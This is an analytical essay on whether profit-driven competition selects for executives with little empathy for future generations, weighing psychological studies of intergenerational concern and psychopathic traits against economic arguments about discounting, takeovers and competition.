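# Do profit-driven economies select for people with little empathy for future generations?

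## What the claim says and what would have to be true

In a profit-driven economy, which most writers call capitalism, private owners or their managers make most decisions about what to produce while competing in markets. Critics have complained for more than a century about the kind of person who gets ahead in such an economy, and some now count people not yet born among those harmed. They argue roughly that a manager who feels nothing for people living eighty years from now will do profitable things that a more empathetic rival would refuse to do, so over time people without that empathy end up running the firms.

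Some versions of the claim are much stronger than others. Ben Hillier's essay *Capitalism is sociopathic*, in the Australian socialist newspaper Red Flag, is a typical popular version, in which business rewards and requires ruthless conduct. The Belgian psychologist Paul Verhaeghe (2014), in *Neoliberalism Has Brought Out the Worst in Us* in The Guardian, argued that an economy which rewards psychopathic traits has changed people's ethics and personalities. (Psychopathic traits are boldness, callousness and poor restraint. Psychologists measure them on a scale, and a high score is not a clinical diagnosis.) Priels (2024), in *Psychopathy Incorporated*, goes furthest and wants to make capitalism a crime. Management researchers are more restrained. Boddy, Ladyshewsky and Galvin (2010), in *Leaders without ethics in global business*, describe "corporate psychopaths" as ruthless employees who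 join organisations and win promotion to the top.

Few of these writers discuss future generations at any length. Elena Ising is an exception. Her University of Manchester blog post, *The Corporate Psychopath and Their Implications for Climate Change*, blames callous chief executives for their companies' neglect of the climate. The others mostly give no argument that callous people also care little about future generations, although this is one of the easier steps to doubt.

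A fair version of the claim, without the diagnosis and the insults, is that where competing private owners control more of production, people with little empathy are more likely to gain control of decisions with long-lasting effects than they would be under other arrangements, and that people who live later are worse off as a result. This could be true even if many executives are kind.

The words "more of" imply that capitalism comes in degrees. The philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh (2025) takes this view in *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, since no economy is purely capitalist and states and other bodies always do some of the producing. His definition excludes command economies, where officials decide by political power and without market competition; feudal economies, where birth decides; and some forms of market socialism, where workers' cooperatives compete with one another. A free-market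 reply to Verhaeghe in Mises Wire objected that he blames voluntary exchange in general, and that the prevailing system is actually a corporatism that the state subsidises and controls. If capitalism comes in degrees, the critics should expect selection for people with little empathy for future generations to strengthen as market-driven private ownership spreads, while the defenders should expect it to weaken as subsidy and protection fall away.

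### Five links

The claim holds only if each of these is true:

1. People with little empathy neglect future generations more than other people do.
2. Owners and managers who neglect future generations do better in competition than those who do not.
3. People low in empathy therefore gain more power over production.
4. Their character, and not only their situation, changes what firms do.
5. All this happens more in profit-driven economies than under other systems.

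Someone who thinks each link is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the probability of the whole chain at about one in three. The claim is therefore much more ambitious than it sounds when stated briefly, though this doesn't refute it.

The usual reason for thinking that neglecting future generations is profitable is that harm to them is an externality, an effect on others that the price of a good does not reflect. People born in 2100 cannot sue, strike or switch to a competitor today, so harm to them need not appear among a firm's costs. Venkatesh builds a full argument on this point. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that freedom from scruple and from sympathy helps an individual to get rich, "within fairly wide limits". He also described a selection process in which people rise into the wealthy class by being good at acquiring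 wealth, and families that lose this ability lose their fortunes and drop out.

More recent writers point to how companies promote people. According to Third Bit's blog essay *The Corporation as Psychopath* (2026), close colleagues learn whose confident forecasts turn out wrong and who stops being charming once they have what they want. But in a company of thousands, the people who decide on promotions have often seen a candidate only in a few meetings and presentations. Fortune (2021) adds that charisma and persuasiveness are mistaken for leadership, and Durham University's *Professor Susanne Braun explores the dark side of leadership* (2026) makes a similar point about seeming confident and decisive.

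This may well be right, but the claim needs a different mechanism. This one doesn't depend on profit or on leaving costs to later people, so it would work just as well in a ministry or an army. If impressive talkers rise in every large organisation, callous people do gain power, but the "therefore" in the third link is wrong and the fifth link is not supported.

The critics disagree about whether character matters once someone has the job. Ising wants boards to look for empathy when they appoint chief executives, and her model is Ray Anderson, the founder of the carpet-tile company Interface, who in 1994 set out to eliminate its environmental impact by 2020. Red Flag expects nothing from such appointments, because somebody else would replace a reformed billionaire. *Corporate Psychopathy*, a teaching note from Auburn University, has students argue whether scandals come from psychopaths in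 high posts or from an unethical organisational culture. Kickul (2026), in *The Dark Side of Leadership*, asks whether personality or incentives and outside pressure better explain what harmful leaders do. The more the post dictates the conduct, the less it matters who is selected for it, even if boardrooms are full of callous people.

Popular versions of the claim are weakest when they compare profit-driven economies with other systems. Friedrich Hayek (1944), in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, made a similar argument about the opposite kind of society, a totalitarian state that plans the economy. He argued that such a state has many jobs that call for cruelty, deception and spying. People with firm moral beliefs avoid those jobs, unscrupulous people take them, and those jobs lead to the highest posts. Henry Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, reports that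 the Cambridge risk researcher Luke Kemp thinks dominance hierarchies of every age, from the first king of Egypt to the modern boardroom, have favoured people high in the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (being manipulative and calculating). Priels, though hostile to capitalism, also calls psychopathy in power "trans-historical". The Conversation's *How to stop psychopaths and narcissists from winning positions of power* applies the idea to governments, arguing that callous people want power and empathic people mostly do not.

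If Kemp is right, hierarchy selects for people with little empathy for future generations, and the pursuit of profit is at most one form of hierarchy. A critic of capitalism then has to show that markets select for such people more strongly than parties, courts or armies do. Hayek's defenders have to show that markets do so less strongly.

### Selection, formation and constraint

Suppose a chemical firm has a batch of toxic sludge. Safe treatment costs $10 million. Burying the sludge in steel drums costs almost nothing, and the drums will hold for about sixty years, by which time everyone on the board will have retired or died. The firm buries it. Three explanations are possible, and they differ most clearly in what they predict would happen if a kinder person became chief executive.

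The first is selection, in which people who already have a trait are more likely to enter, rise, survive or grow rich. The chief executive never cared who would drink the water, and his indifference helped him get promoted because he made savings that other candidates were reluctant to make. If a kinder woman replaced him, the firm would treat its waste for as long as she stayed, but the same promotion process would probably produce another man like him after she left.

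Formation means that living or working under a system changes people. Suppose a manager joined a firm at twenty-five as considerate as anyone, and thirty years of praise for cutting costs made him less so. A personality test on his first day would have found nothing unusual. A kinder successor from outside would treat the firm's waste at first, but would gradually come to see things as he did.

Under constraint, competition or pay makes people act the same way whatever their traits. A manager buries his firm's sludge because rival firms bury theirs, customers buy the cheapest product, and his bonus depends on this year's earnings. A successor who cares more about future generations either buries the waste too, though it troubles her, or pays for treatment, and then the firm loses orders and the board dismisses her.

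On all three accounts, a law that forced every firm to treat its waste would stop firms from burying it if the penalties were stiff enough. The success of regulation therefore cannot show which account is right, but executives' attitudes to the law might. If the constraint account is right, a kind executive should welcome a rule that also binds her competitors. The writer Jeremy Lent, in *The Smiling Psychopath*, expects this of executives with a conscience.

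Most authors mix at least two of the explanations. Veblen did distinguish "educating" people from weeding them out, and thought business did both. Verhaeghe puts rewards for certain traits (selection) and altered personalities (formation) in the same sentence. Red Flag uses all three explanations: narcissists rise faster (selection), owners must be ruthless or go out of business (constraint), and years of giving orders coarsen people (formation). Lent says that the corporation behaves like a psychopath while most chief executives are decent people (constraint), then adds that firms weed out those who keep refusing to go along (selection).

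That last remark shows how constraint can turn into selection, though perhaps a weaker selection than Lent's phrase suggests, because boards have to judge managers by their conduct and can only guess at what they feel. In an invented example, 50 of 100 managers are low in empathy. Sixty percent of the low-empathy managers bury their waste, against 40 percent of the others. Firms keep 90 percent of the managers who bury waste and only 50 percent of those who pay for treatment. Then 37 of the low-empathy managers and 33 of the others keep their jobs, so even this harsh penalty for decent conduct raises the low-empathy share only from 50 percent to 53. Over ten rounds of promotion, the same filter would raise it to about 76 percent.

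If the pressure were so strong that all 100 managers buried their waste, firms would keep the same fraction of each group, and there would be no selection for callousness. Selection by character weakens as competition dictates more of what managers do, so a critic cannot hold both explanations at full strength.

### Empathy, patience and duty

Empathy is sharing, or being moved by, another's feelings. Concern for future generations is a willingness to give something up now for people who will live later. It is one case of being prosocial, which means accepting less for oneself so that others do better. People can come to have this concern, or fail to, in several ways. Patience means giving later benefits nearly the same weight as present ones, whoever receives them. A sense of duty to later people is a belief about what one owes them, and a person can hold it without much feeling.

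Economists express patience through the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which someone marks down a later benefit or cost. At a rate *r*, a cost *C* that falls *t* years from now counts today as *C*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. Suppose the buried drums will cause $100 million of damage in sixty years, and the firm knows it will have to pay. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the damage counts as $5.4 million today, less than the $10 million for treatment, so burial looks cheaper. At 1 percent, it counts as $55 million and the firm treats the sludge. A manager who uses the 5 percent rate may still care a great deal about other people.

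Veblen described the opposite character. His "ideal pecuniary man" resembles a criminal in his disregard for other people's feelings and for the remoter effects of his actions, but he works more steadily and farsightedly towards his own distant ends. Such an owner would treat the sludge if he or his estate would otherwise have to pay for it later, but his patience would not help strangers who had to pay instead. So patience without empathy can protect later people, but only where their interests coincide with the owner's.

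A manager might have empathy and still neglect future generations. She visits sick employees and cannot bear to close a plant, so she spends the water treatment money on saving jobs. She does not picture the people who will one day drink the water, and she has never thought much about what anyone owes them. In this case, her empathy leads her to harm them. An engineer might be unmoved by other people's troubles and unable to save a month's salary, yet pay for treatment because he believes nobody may leave poison for others to find.

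The engineer would probably score worst of the three on a test of callousness and restraint, yet he is the one who spares the later residents. We therefore can't use the number of unempathic executives to judge how executives treat the future, at least until someone shows that real people with less empathy also treat the future worse.

### What could test each link

Psychological experiments can address whether empathy extends to future people. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, for instance, reports experiments in which participants imagine another person's suffering in the future. The researchers examine how participants value future generations' welfare and how much they give to future-oriented charities. Economic theory can help answer whether neglecting future generations is profitable. Laboratory markets can also help, because experimenters can add or remove competition while keeping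 the same participants, as can games in which one group decides how much of a resource to leave to the next.

The obvious way to test whether less empathic people rise in business is to give a personality test to workers at different ranks, as Boddy and his colleagues did in 2008 with a sample of 346 white-collar workers. But if senior workers score as more callous, one round of testing can't show whether callous juniors were promoted or whether rising made people callous. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly over their careers, or test students before they enter business.

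In choice experiments, researchers can vary the incentives that the same manager faces. Company records of pay, dismissals and changes of chief executive come closest to the thought experiment with the sludge, but boards do not replace chief executives at random, and a board that appoints a kinder one may already have decided to clean up. Only comparisons between societies bear directly on the fifth link, which is likely to be the hardest of the five to settle because societies differ in many ways besides how they organise production.

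## Whether empathy is what makes people care about future generations

The first link is the assumption that people with little empathy neglect future generations more than other people do. Psychologists have only recently begun to test this, mostly with short online surveys of American volunteers paid a few dollars at most. Their results suggest that callous people care somewhat less about future generations. But the difference is small, and most people's neglect of the future has little to do with callousness.

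### Feeling less for people further off

The psychologists Matthew Coleman and David DeSteno ran the four experiments in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* with 4,698 people in all, and the task was very simple. In the first experiment, 399 participants read about a woman called Mary who trips on her daily jog and breaks her ankle. Some read that this happened in 2022, the present year, and others that it happened in 2047. They rated their own distress about it from 1 to 9, and then rated Mary's pain. Those who read about 2047 felt less distress, by 0.23 standard deviations. (Psychologists call this measure *d*. It is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.)

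Coleman and DeSteno tested whether people simply expect future pain to hurt less. People make a similar mistake about their own feelings, predicting that a sum of money will please them less if it arrives in a month than if it arrives today. Participants in these experiments predicted only Mary's pain, not their own feelings, and they expected her to suffer about as much in 2047 as in 2022. Their ratings were slightly lower for future pain, but the difference could have been due to chance. Persuading people that future injuries will hurt would therefore probably do little good, since they already know this and still mind future injuries less.

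In the second experiment, 672 people imagined Mary struggling to breathe, and the gap in distress was similar (*d* = 0.28). More surprisingly, participants who imagined her ill in 2048 agreed more strongly that people born 25, 50 or 100 years from now matter as much as people alive today. They averaged 4.3 on a seven-point scale, against 3.8 for those who imagined her ill in the present. They felt less for the future Mary, but thinking about her seems to have reminded them that future people will exist. Even so, participants as a whole leaned towards treating three patients now rather than 300 in fifty years.

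Coleman and DeSteno then told 2,448 people that they could give up to $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works against air pollution, and described the beneficiaries as living either now or 200 years from now. The average gift was $10.50 for people living now and $9.89 for people living in 200 years. This drop (*d* = 0.09) was much smaller than the drop in empathy (*d* = 0.34). Coleman and DeSteno attribute the whole drop in giving to the lower empathy. This may be right, but participants rated their feelings after choosing what to give, and some of them may have reported feelings that matched their gift. Also, only five participants, chosen at random, would have their decisions carried out, so giving the full $20 cost about four cents on average.

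In the last experiment, some of the 1,179 participants spent thirty seconds imagining Mary's face and the sounds she would make 200 years from now. Their empathy rose to the level that other participants reported for a present-day Mary. But no group spent thirty seconds imagining the present-day Mary, so vivid imagining may raise empathy for anybody, not only future people. Imagining future people vividly is also harder outside a laboratory. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) point out that uncertainty about the future makes future events harder to picture, and a manager who buries toxic waste for sixty years doesn't know who will be living nearby when the drums leak.

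### People who care about the far future

Some people do care about the far future. In *Caring for present and future generations alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) reanalysed an older study and ran five new ones, with 4,032 people in total. They preregistered the new studies, which means they published their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants answered seven questions, on a scale from 0 to 100, about whether present action can and should protect humanity's future. They answered each question for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. The researchers classed anyone who averaged at least 75 for the nearest date, and no lower for the later ones, as a "longtermist". (The word usually refers to a philosophical movement which holds that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority, but few of these people had any connection with it.) Between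 a fifth and a third of participants in each study qualified. Using a different method, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 20 percent of people show impartial concern for all future generations.

Qualifying as a longtermist is easy, because the questions do not ask anyone to give up something today. The researchers measured how much these people value others by having participants place various people, animals and things in circles of moral concern, from 0 (outside the boundary) to 3 (the inner circle). In the first of the new studies, most participants' regard for a future person dropped from 1.37 at 100 years to 0.59 at 100,000 years, while longtermists' regard dropped only from 1.69 to 1.35.

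Across all six studies, longtermists gave more regard than others did to future people (*d* = 0.77) and also to people, animals and nature in the present (*d* = 0.37), including members of other religions and similar outgroups. These results don't support critics' suspicion that longtermists neglect the living. In one study of 521 people, the difference in regard for the present was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Even longtermists ranked future people below outgroups and nature.

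This helps the critics of capitalism, because it suggests that people who are indifferent to strangers also tend to be indifferent to future generations. *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment* (Law, Amormino and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries. The researchers measured how quickly each student's generosity fell as the recipient became more socially distant, and how quickly rewards lost their value for the student as the delay grew. Both measures predicted concern for future generations, but generosity to socially distant people predicted it better than patience did. An economy that promoted ungenerous people would therefore probably promote people with less concern for future generations, even if they were patient investors.

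Generosity is not the same as empathy, though. In the study of 521 people, Syropoulos and colleagues also measured perspective taking, the habit of putting oneself in another person's place, which psychologists treat as one part of empathy. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, its correlation with moral regard for future people was 0.03, compared with 0.43 for a sense of obligation to future generations. In the follow-up with 1,166 people, longtermists rated their obligation at 71 out of 100, and the others rated theirs at 29.

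There are two reasons to be cautious about this contrast. First, saying that one feels obliged to protect future people is nearly the same as saying that one is morally concerned about them, so the two answers were almost certain to agree. Second, perspective taking is the less emotional part of empathy. The researchers did not measure how strongly participants share other people's distress, which is closer to what critics mean when they call executives unfeeling.

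### Duty, legacy and gratitude

A person who feels little empathy for later generations might still act for them out of a sense of duty. *Responsibility to Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a preregistered experiment on climate change, an appeal to responsibility moved participants in a pro-environmental direction. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) cite earlier findings that concern for future generations seems to have little or no relation to political identity, so in principle a free-market executive is as likely to have it as a socialist. Appeals to responsibility might therefore reach people whom green campaigns usually do not.

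Responsibility also seems to go with foresight. In *A Future Beyond Ourselves*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues pooled five samples with 2,244 people and found a correlation of 0.48 between considering the later consequences of one's own actions and feeling responsible for future generations. They warn that the figure may be too high because the original surveys dealt with climate change, which brought future generations to mind. Foresight in this sense is also more than patience with money. When Syropoulos, Law and Young had 770 people choose between smaller sums now and larger sums weeks later, the choices only weakly predicted moral regard for future people once the researchers accounted for who was a longtermist.

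The wish to leave a legacy is a more selfish motive, so it may work better on people with little empathy. *A Future Beyond Ourselves* cites several studies in which people with this wish were more concerned about the future and more generous towards it. An industrialist who wants to be remembered can endow a university that serves students for three centuries, even if he feels nothing for them. But a legacy depends on what people can see and attach a name to. People rarely remember a chairman for keeping poison out of a town's water, so I expect this motive to do more for universities than for waste treatment.

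Gratitude to earlier generations could lead people to help later ones, as if repaying a debt. Surveys link such gratitude with concern for the future, but in four of the five pooled samples the experimenters had also tried to change how participants saw past generations, and this had no effect. Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) describes an experiment in which just thinking about future generations made people more willing to make sacrifices for them. The effect did not appear in men, who still hold most of the top jobs in business.

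None of these researchers tested whether duty or vanity makes people with little empathy act for future generations. The closest evidence comes from studies of callous traits.

### Callous people and later generations

Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the personality of (exceptional) intergenerational concern*, gave personality tests to 4,787 Americans across six studies. The table compares longtermists with everyone else in two of the studies and includes rough correlations calculated from the differences between the two groups.

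| Trait | Participants | Difference (*d*) | Rough correlation with being a longtermist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, short scale | 782 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| Psychopathy, longer scale | 783 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| Meanness | 783 | 0.53 | −0.23 |
| Poor restraint | 783 | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| Boldness | 783 | 0.11 | not significant |
| Manipulative tactics | 783 | 0.58 | −0.25 |

Meanness is the trait closest to a lack of empathy; people who score high on it agree with statements such as "I enjoy pushing people around sometimes". A randomly chosen longtermist would be less mean than another randomly chosen participant about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if meanness and longtermism were unrelated. Sorting people into two groups weakens the measured correlations, so the true ones are probably a little larger.

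Boldness had no clear relation to concern for the future. This matters for the argument that large organisations promote impressive talkers. If firms select for psychopathic traits mainly because they like bold people, the part of psychopathy they select for may not harm later generations.

The relation also nearly vanished when Syropoulos and colleagues looked at choices instead of opinions. In their last study, with 973 people, those identified as longtermists by questionnaire scored slightly lower on psychopathy (*d* = 0.16). But people who favoured future recipients when dividing money between the present and the future did not score significantly lower than others (*d* = 0.05). People who gave part of a $10 bonus to a fund for the long-term future didn't either, and if anything scored a little higher. Sadism, the enjoyment of others' pain, was lower among those who favoured future recipients,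 but not among donors. Donors were also more narcissistic than those who kept the whole bonus (*d* = 0.28), which the researchers attributed to a wish to look good. So some narcissistic people do give money to benefit the future, at least when it costs them only a few dollars.

Other studies point in a similar direction but don't settle how large the effect is. In *Generational Egoism*, Próchniak, Próchniak and colleagues (2025) wrote a nine-item questionnaire about putting one's own generation first and gave it to 161 mostly young Poles. High scorers tended to be more psychopathic, narcissistic and Machiavellian, but in a sample that size, a correlation of only about 0.15 counts as significant. *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy* found modest links between all four facets and a preference for smaller, earlier rewards. This impatience fits poorly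 with Veblen's farsighted predator, and it might hold people with psychopathic traits back in any career that rewards planning.

The evidence on environmental behaviour is mixed. *Dark personalities perceive pro-environmental behaviors as more costly and less beneficial* (Dolan, 2022) reports research in which people with dark traits engaged in less environmentally friendly behaviour and found it more of a burden to do so. Yet PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to engagement in environmental activism* describes a study in which Machiavellian and narcissistic people were more involved in environmental activism, while psychopathy had no significant relation to it. Unlike sorting rubbish at home, activism offers allies and an audience, which may explain the difference.

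### Leaders and everyone else

A chief executive one standard deviation above average in meanness would be meaner than about five people in six. If the correlation of −0.23 also holds for the circles of moral concern, his regard for people living a century from now would be about 0.2 points lower than the average person's, on a scale from 0 to 3. Ordinary participants gave their families and other people close to them an average of 2.86, and a person living 100 years from now about 1.4. That difference is around seven times as large as the one between the executive and the average person.

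An economy could therefore badly neglect future generations even if it didn't select for people with unusually little empathy. If firms chose their chief executives by lottery, most of those chosen would still feel less empathy for the people who will live beside the buried waste than for the employees whose jobs depend on cheap disposal.

A critic can fairly reply that small differences sometimes have large effects. A manager who is only slightly more willing than others to bury waste may determine whether a whole river valley is polluted. Online surveys also include few extremely callous people and offer tiny stakes, so they could miss a difference that appears when treating the waste costs $10 million. Games played across generations come closer to such a choice. But even a strong link between callousness and neglect would not be evidence of selection if executives were no more callous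 than anyone else. The critic has to show that executives are more callous, and that they differ in meanness and not merely in boldness.

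## Theoretical arguments that competition drives out concern for the future

The best-known argument that competition makes businesses neglect the future is Karl Marx's, which gives the owners' character almost no role. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), he described British factory owners who worked people to an early death even though industry would still need workers a generation later. Each owner could replace his workers with people from the countryside or Ireland, so he gained little by keeping them healthy. Marx compared this to a stock swindle, in which everyone knows a crash will come and hopes it will ruin somebody else. He gave the owners the motto "Après moi le déluge" (after me, the flood). But he added that, on the whole, this did not depend on the individual owner's good or ill will, because free competition imposed "external coercive laws" on every owner.

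Venkatesh extends this argument to people who will live centuries from now, and he sets it out in steps that one can check separately.

### People who cannot pay

The first step is that harm to future people is an externality. In principle, the people who suffer from a firm's emissions could pay it to stop. This is hard to arrange even among the living, because a stable climate is a public good. Everybody benefits from it whether or not they have contributed, so each person has a reason to let others pay. Living people can sometimes agree to share the cost, but people born in 2200 cannot join the agreement, however much they would have given.

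Venkatesh uses Alphabet, Google's parent company, to illustrate the problem. Suppose it invented something that made human extinction less likely. Its shareholders want to stay alive, so the company would have some reason to use the invention, but only if doing so cost less than the value they place on their own safety. The benefit to billions of other people, and to everyone born later, would add nothing to its profits.

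The philosopher John Broome points out that a chain of owners, each planning to sell to the next, can make today's prices reflect what later people will want, though Venkatesh thinks such a chain is likely to break over thousands of years. But nobody can sell a stable climate or clean groundwater this way, so this first step is hard to dispute for the harms that worry critics most.

### Why managers discount more than a planner would

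Venkatesh argues that even if a law made companies pay, a century from now, for the harm they cause today, investors would give the payment too little weight. US government bonds have paid an average of 1.7 percent a year above inflation over thirty years. At that rate, about $185,000 invested now grows to $1 million in 100 years, so an investor has no financial reason to spend more than that today to avoid a $1 million bill then. At 7 percent a year, she would spend no more than about $1,150.

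A planner who cared equally about all generations would also discount future benefits a little, because society might not survive to enjoy them. Venkatesh puts this risk at 0.1 percent a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. An investor's risk must be larger, because markets could not outlast society, and a revolution or a change in moral opinion could wipe out her assets even if everyone went on living.

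The logic is sound, but it does not show how much larger the risk is, and comparing 1.7 percent with 0.1 percent exaggerates the gap. Stern's figure applies to people's welfare, while the bond rate applies to money. If later people are richer, an extra dollar will do less for them, so even an impartial planner should mark down future dollars. Economists often use a formula named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

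*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate for money, *δ* is the yearly risk of catastrophe, *g* is the growth of income per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Suppose incomes grow by 1.3 percent a year and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income (*η* = 1). The planner's rate is then 0.1 + 1.3 = 1.4 percent, not far below the investor's.

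Managers probably discount much more than either. An investor can spread her money over many firms, but a manager depends on one firm, which may fail, and he may retire or lose his job before a project pays off. If he applies the bond rate and also sees a 5 percent chance each year that he will be gone, his discount rate is about 7 percent.

| Who is discounting | Yearly rate | Weight today of $1 million of harm in 100 years |
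|---|---|---|
| Planner, if later people are no richer | 0.1% | $905,000 |
| Planner, if incomes grow by 1.3% a year | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Investor in US government bonds | 1.7% | $185,000 |
| Manager with a 5% yearly chance of leaving | 7% | $1,150 |

Companies can pay managers in shares so that they think more like owners. Venkatesh expects this to help only somewhat, because owners also have to allow for the firm's possible failure.

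The large gap in the table comes from the manager's position. A kind manager with the same contract would have the same financial reason to ignore a bill that arrives in a century. He might still act against that incentive, and Venkatesh next considers managers who try.

### The chief executive who refuses

Venkatesh imagines that Alphabet could profit from a product that makes human extinction more likely, but its chief executive holds it back out of concern for the long-term future. Profits fall behind, investors move their money to less scrupulous firms, and Alphabet dismisses her. Her successor shares her concern but expects a rival to sell something similar anyway, so she releases the product rather than risk her job and the company for nothing. Venkatesh thinks the same thing is happening in AI, where many developers have grave fears about what they are building but competition pushes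 them to continue.

His historical example is Citigroup before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Its chief executive, Chuck Prince, at first kept the bank out of the boom in investments backed by American mortgages. The bank's profits and share price lagged behind its rivals', Prince's own position came under pressure, and from 2005 he expanded the business rapidly. He later explained that as long as the music was playing, "you got to get up and dance".

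Prince changed course himself, so nobody had to replace him with a more reckless man. In the Alphabet story, the company replaces its chief executive with another woman who cares about the future, so the proportion of caring executives stays the same. Both cases illustrate competition constraining what executives do. Finding out whether companies regularly replace restrained executives with indifferent ones would require company data.

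The successor's reasoning also holds only if a rival has a similar product ready. If Alphabet were years ahead of its rivals, holding back would delay the danger by years, and she could no longer tell herself that holding back made no difference.

### Poorer owners and hostile bidders

Competition can also make people behave less ethically before anyone loses a job. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) treats ethical conduct as a normal good, something people buy more of as they get richer. Suppose a factory owner earns $200,000 a year after spending an extra $30,000 to employ adults instead of children. Rivals who employ children cut their prices, she has to follow, and her income drops to $50,000. Saving the $30,000 would have raised her income by 15 percent before, but now it would raise it by 60 percent. She may start hiring children even though her values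 haven't changed.

Shleifer's examples, such as child labour, corruption and deceptive company accounts, concern harm to living people, but the mechanism should apply at least as well to harm to later generations. He thinks protests can influence a company like Nike, whose brand earns it more than it needs to survive, but achieve little where firms lack such extra profits. Buried waste that will not leak for sixty years is unlikely to provoke many protests at all.

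Two of Shleifer's examples do involve selection. In some countries, senior officials auction off posts in which the holder can collect bribes. Honest candidates cannot afford the price, so the posts go to whoever can extort the most. And during the technology bubble around 2000, Shleifer suggests, shareholders competed for executives who could talk up the share price, whether or not they improved the business. The first example concerns government jobs, so it gives little support to critics of private ownership. In the second, shareholders selected for persuasiveness, and persuasive people may still care about later generations.

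Shleifer is optimistic about the long run. He argues that competition makes societies richer, and that richer people can afford to behave more ethically and tend to adopt more inclusive moral beliefs. By the same reasoning, competition discourages ethical conduct when it lowers owners' incomes, so the outcome depends on whether it lowers those incomes faster than economic growth raises them.

The economists Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, come closer to selection. In their example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to other people. Each shareholder gives this damage a weight *λ* between 0 and 1 when she feels responsible for it. She votes for the clean policy if

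100 > 150 − 60*λ*,

that is, if *λ* is above 5/6. Suppose every shareholder passes this test. A bidder who cares only about money then offers to buy all the shares at a price that values the company at $120. He announces that once he has a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at a price that values it at only $110.

Each small shareholder knows that her own decision will almost certainly not determine whether the bid succeeds. If it succeeds, she does better by having sold at the higher price. If it fails, she can still sell to the bidder and buy her shares back at the old price, which values the company at $100. Selling is better for her in either case, so she sells, and so does everyone else. The company starts to pollute, although all its shareholders would have voted against this, and the bidder gains $30.

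A bidder who wanted to stop the pollution could not reverse the process at a profit, because he would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 once he had cleaned it up. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency "amoral drift". It moves control from people who give weight to the damage to someone who ignores it, so it is a case of selection, at least among owners.

The argument assumes that people feel responsible only when their own choice decides the outcome. Hart and Zingales also consider shareholders who follow Kant's rule of acting as they would want everyone to act. In the example, any such shareholder with a *λ* above one third would refuse to sell, and the bid would fail.

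Hostile bids are also rarer and harder than they used to be. American court decisions have made it difficult for bidders to pay the last shareholders much less than the first. Many companies have "poison pills", defences that in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote, in which people who care about pollution can express that concern. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise market value. More recently, *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) described a dramatic increase in shareholders' pressure on companies over environmental and social issues, sometimes for actions that may lower the share price. Owners can evidently push against the drift, at least for a while.

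### From ruthless firms to ruthless people

Selection could also happen without takeovers, because some firms grow faster than others. For example, two groups of firms might start with equal capital. One grows by 7 percent a year, while the other grows by 5 percent because it avoids harming later generations. After 50 years, the first group has 29.5 times its original capital and the second has 11.5 times. The second group's share of the total is 11.5/(29.5 + 11.5), or about 28 percent. After 100 years, its share is about 13 percent.

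The example assumes that all firms reinvest their growth, that none changes its policy, and that no customer, employee or law rewards restraint. The result also depends heavily on the size of the sacrifice. If sparing later generations lowered annual growth by half a percentage point instead of two, the restrained firms would still hold 44 percent of the capital after 50 years.

Even in the harsher case, the restrained firms grow more than elevenfold. They lose influence but stay in business. They would be driven out only if restraint caused actual losses or investors withdrew their money in search of higher returns.

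The process described so far selects firms by their conduct. It selects people only if managers have enough freedom for their character to affect what they do, and if less empathetic managers choose the harmful policy more often. The firms must also keep appointing similar people, because a firm can have several chief executives in 50 years.

Suppose that managers low in empathy control 60 percent of the capital in the fast-growing group and 40 percent in the restrained group, and that these proportions never change. Their share of all capital then rises from 50 percent to about 54 percent over the 50 years. So competition can cut the restrained firms' share of capital almost in half while only slightly increasing the share that managers low in empathy control.

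The 60–40 split is a reasonable assumption. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 between low empathy and harmful conduct, about as strong as the link Syropoulos and colleagues found between meanness and a lack of concern for the far future. If character determined conduct completely, the share of managers low in empathy would rise to 72 percent. A critic who expects a large effect must therefore show that character affects conduct much more in boardrooms than it seems to in surveys, or that promotion within firms adds substantial selection for low empathy.

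### Whether fiercer competition makes firms less ethical

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, show that fiercer competition often does not make conduct worse, although all these arguments suggest it should. Suppose a can of paint costs $6 to make if the factory buries its waste and $8 if it treats it. The owner would give up $3 a can to spare the people who will one day drink the water, so she spends the extra $2 to treat the waste. If new rivals force the price down from $20 to $10, she still treats it, because treatment still costs $2 a can and she still values it at $3.

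One might object that she will lose more customers to cheaper rivals when there are more of them. She will, but she also loses less with each customer, because competition has already reduced her profit on each can. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that the two effects cancel out exactly if three conditions hold: prices can move freely, the cost of behaving well rises in proportion to output, and owners care about harm in proportion to how much they sell. In their notation, the owner chooses the level of care *a* at which

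*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*).

The left side is how much she values the good that a little more care does per can. The right side is how much this care adds to the cost of a can, plus any fall in what buyers will pay for the can. The number of competitors appears on neither side.

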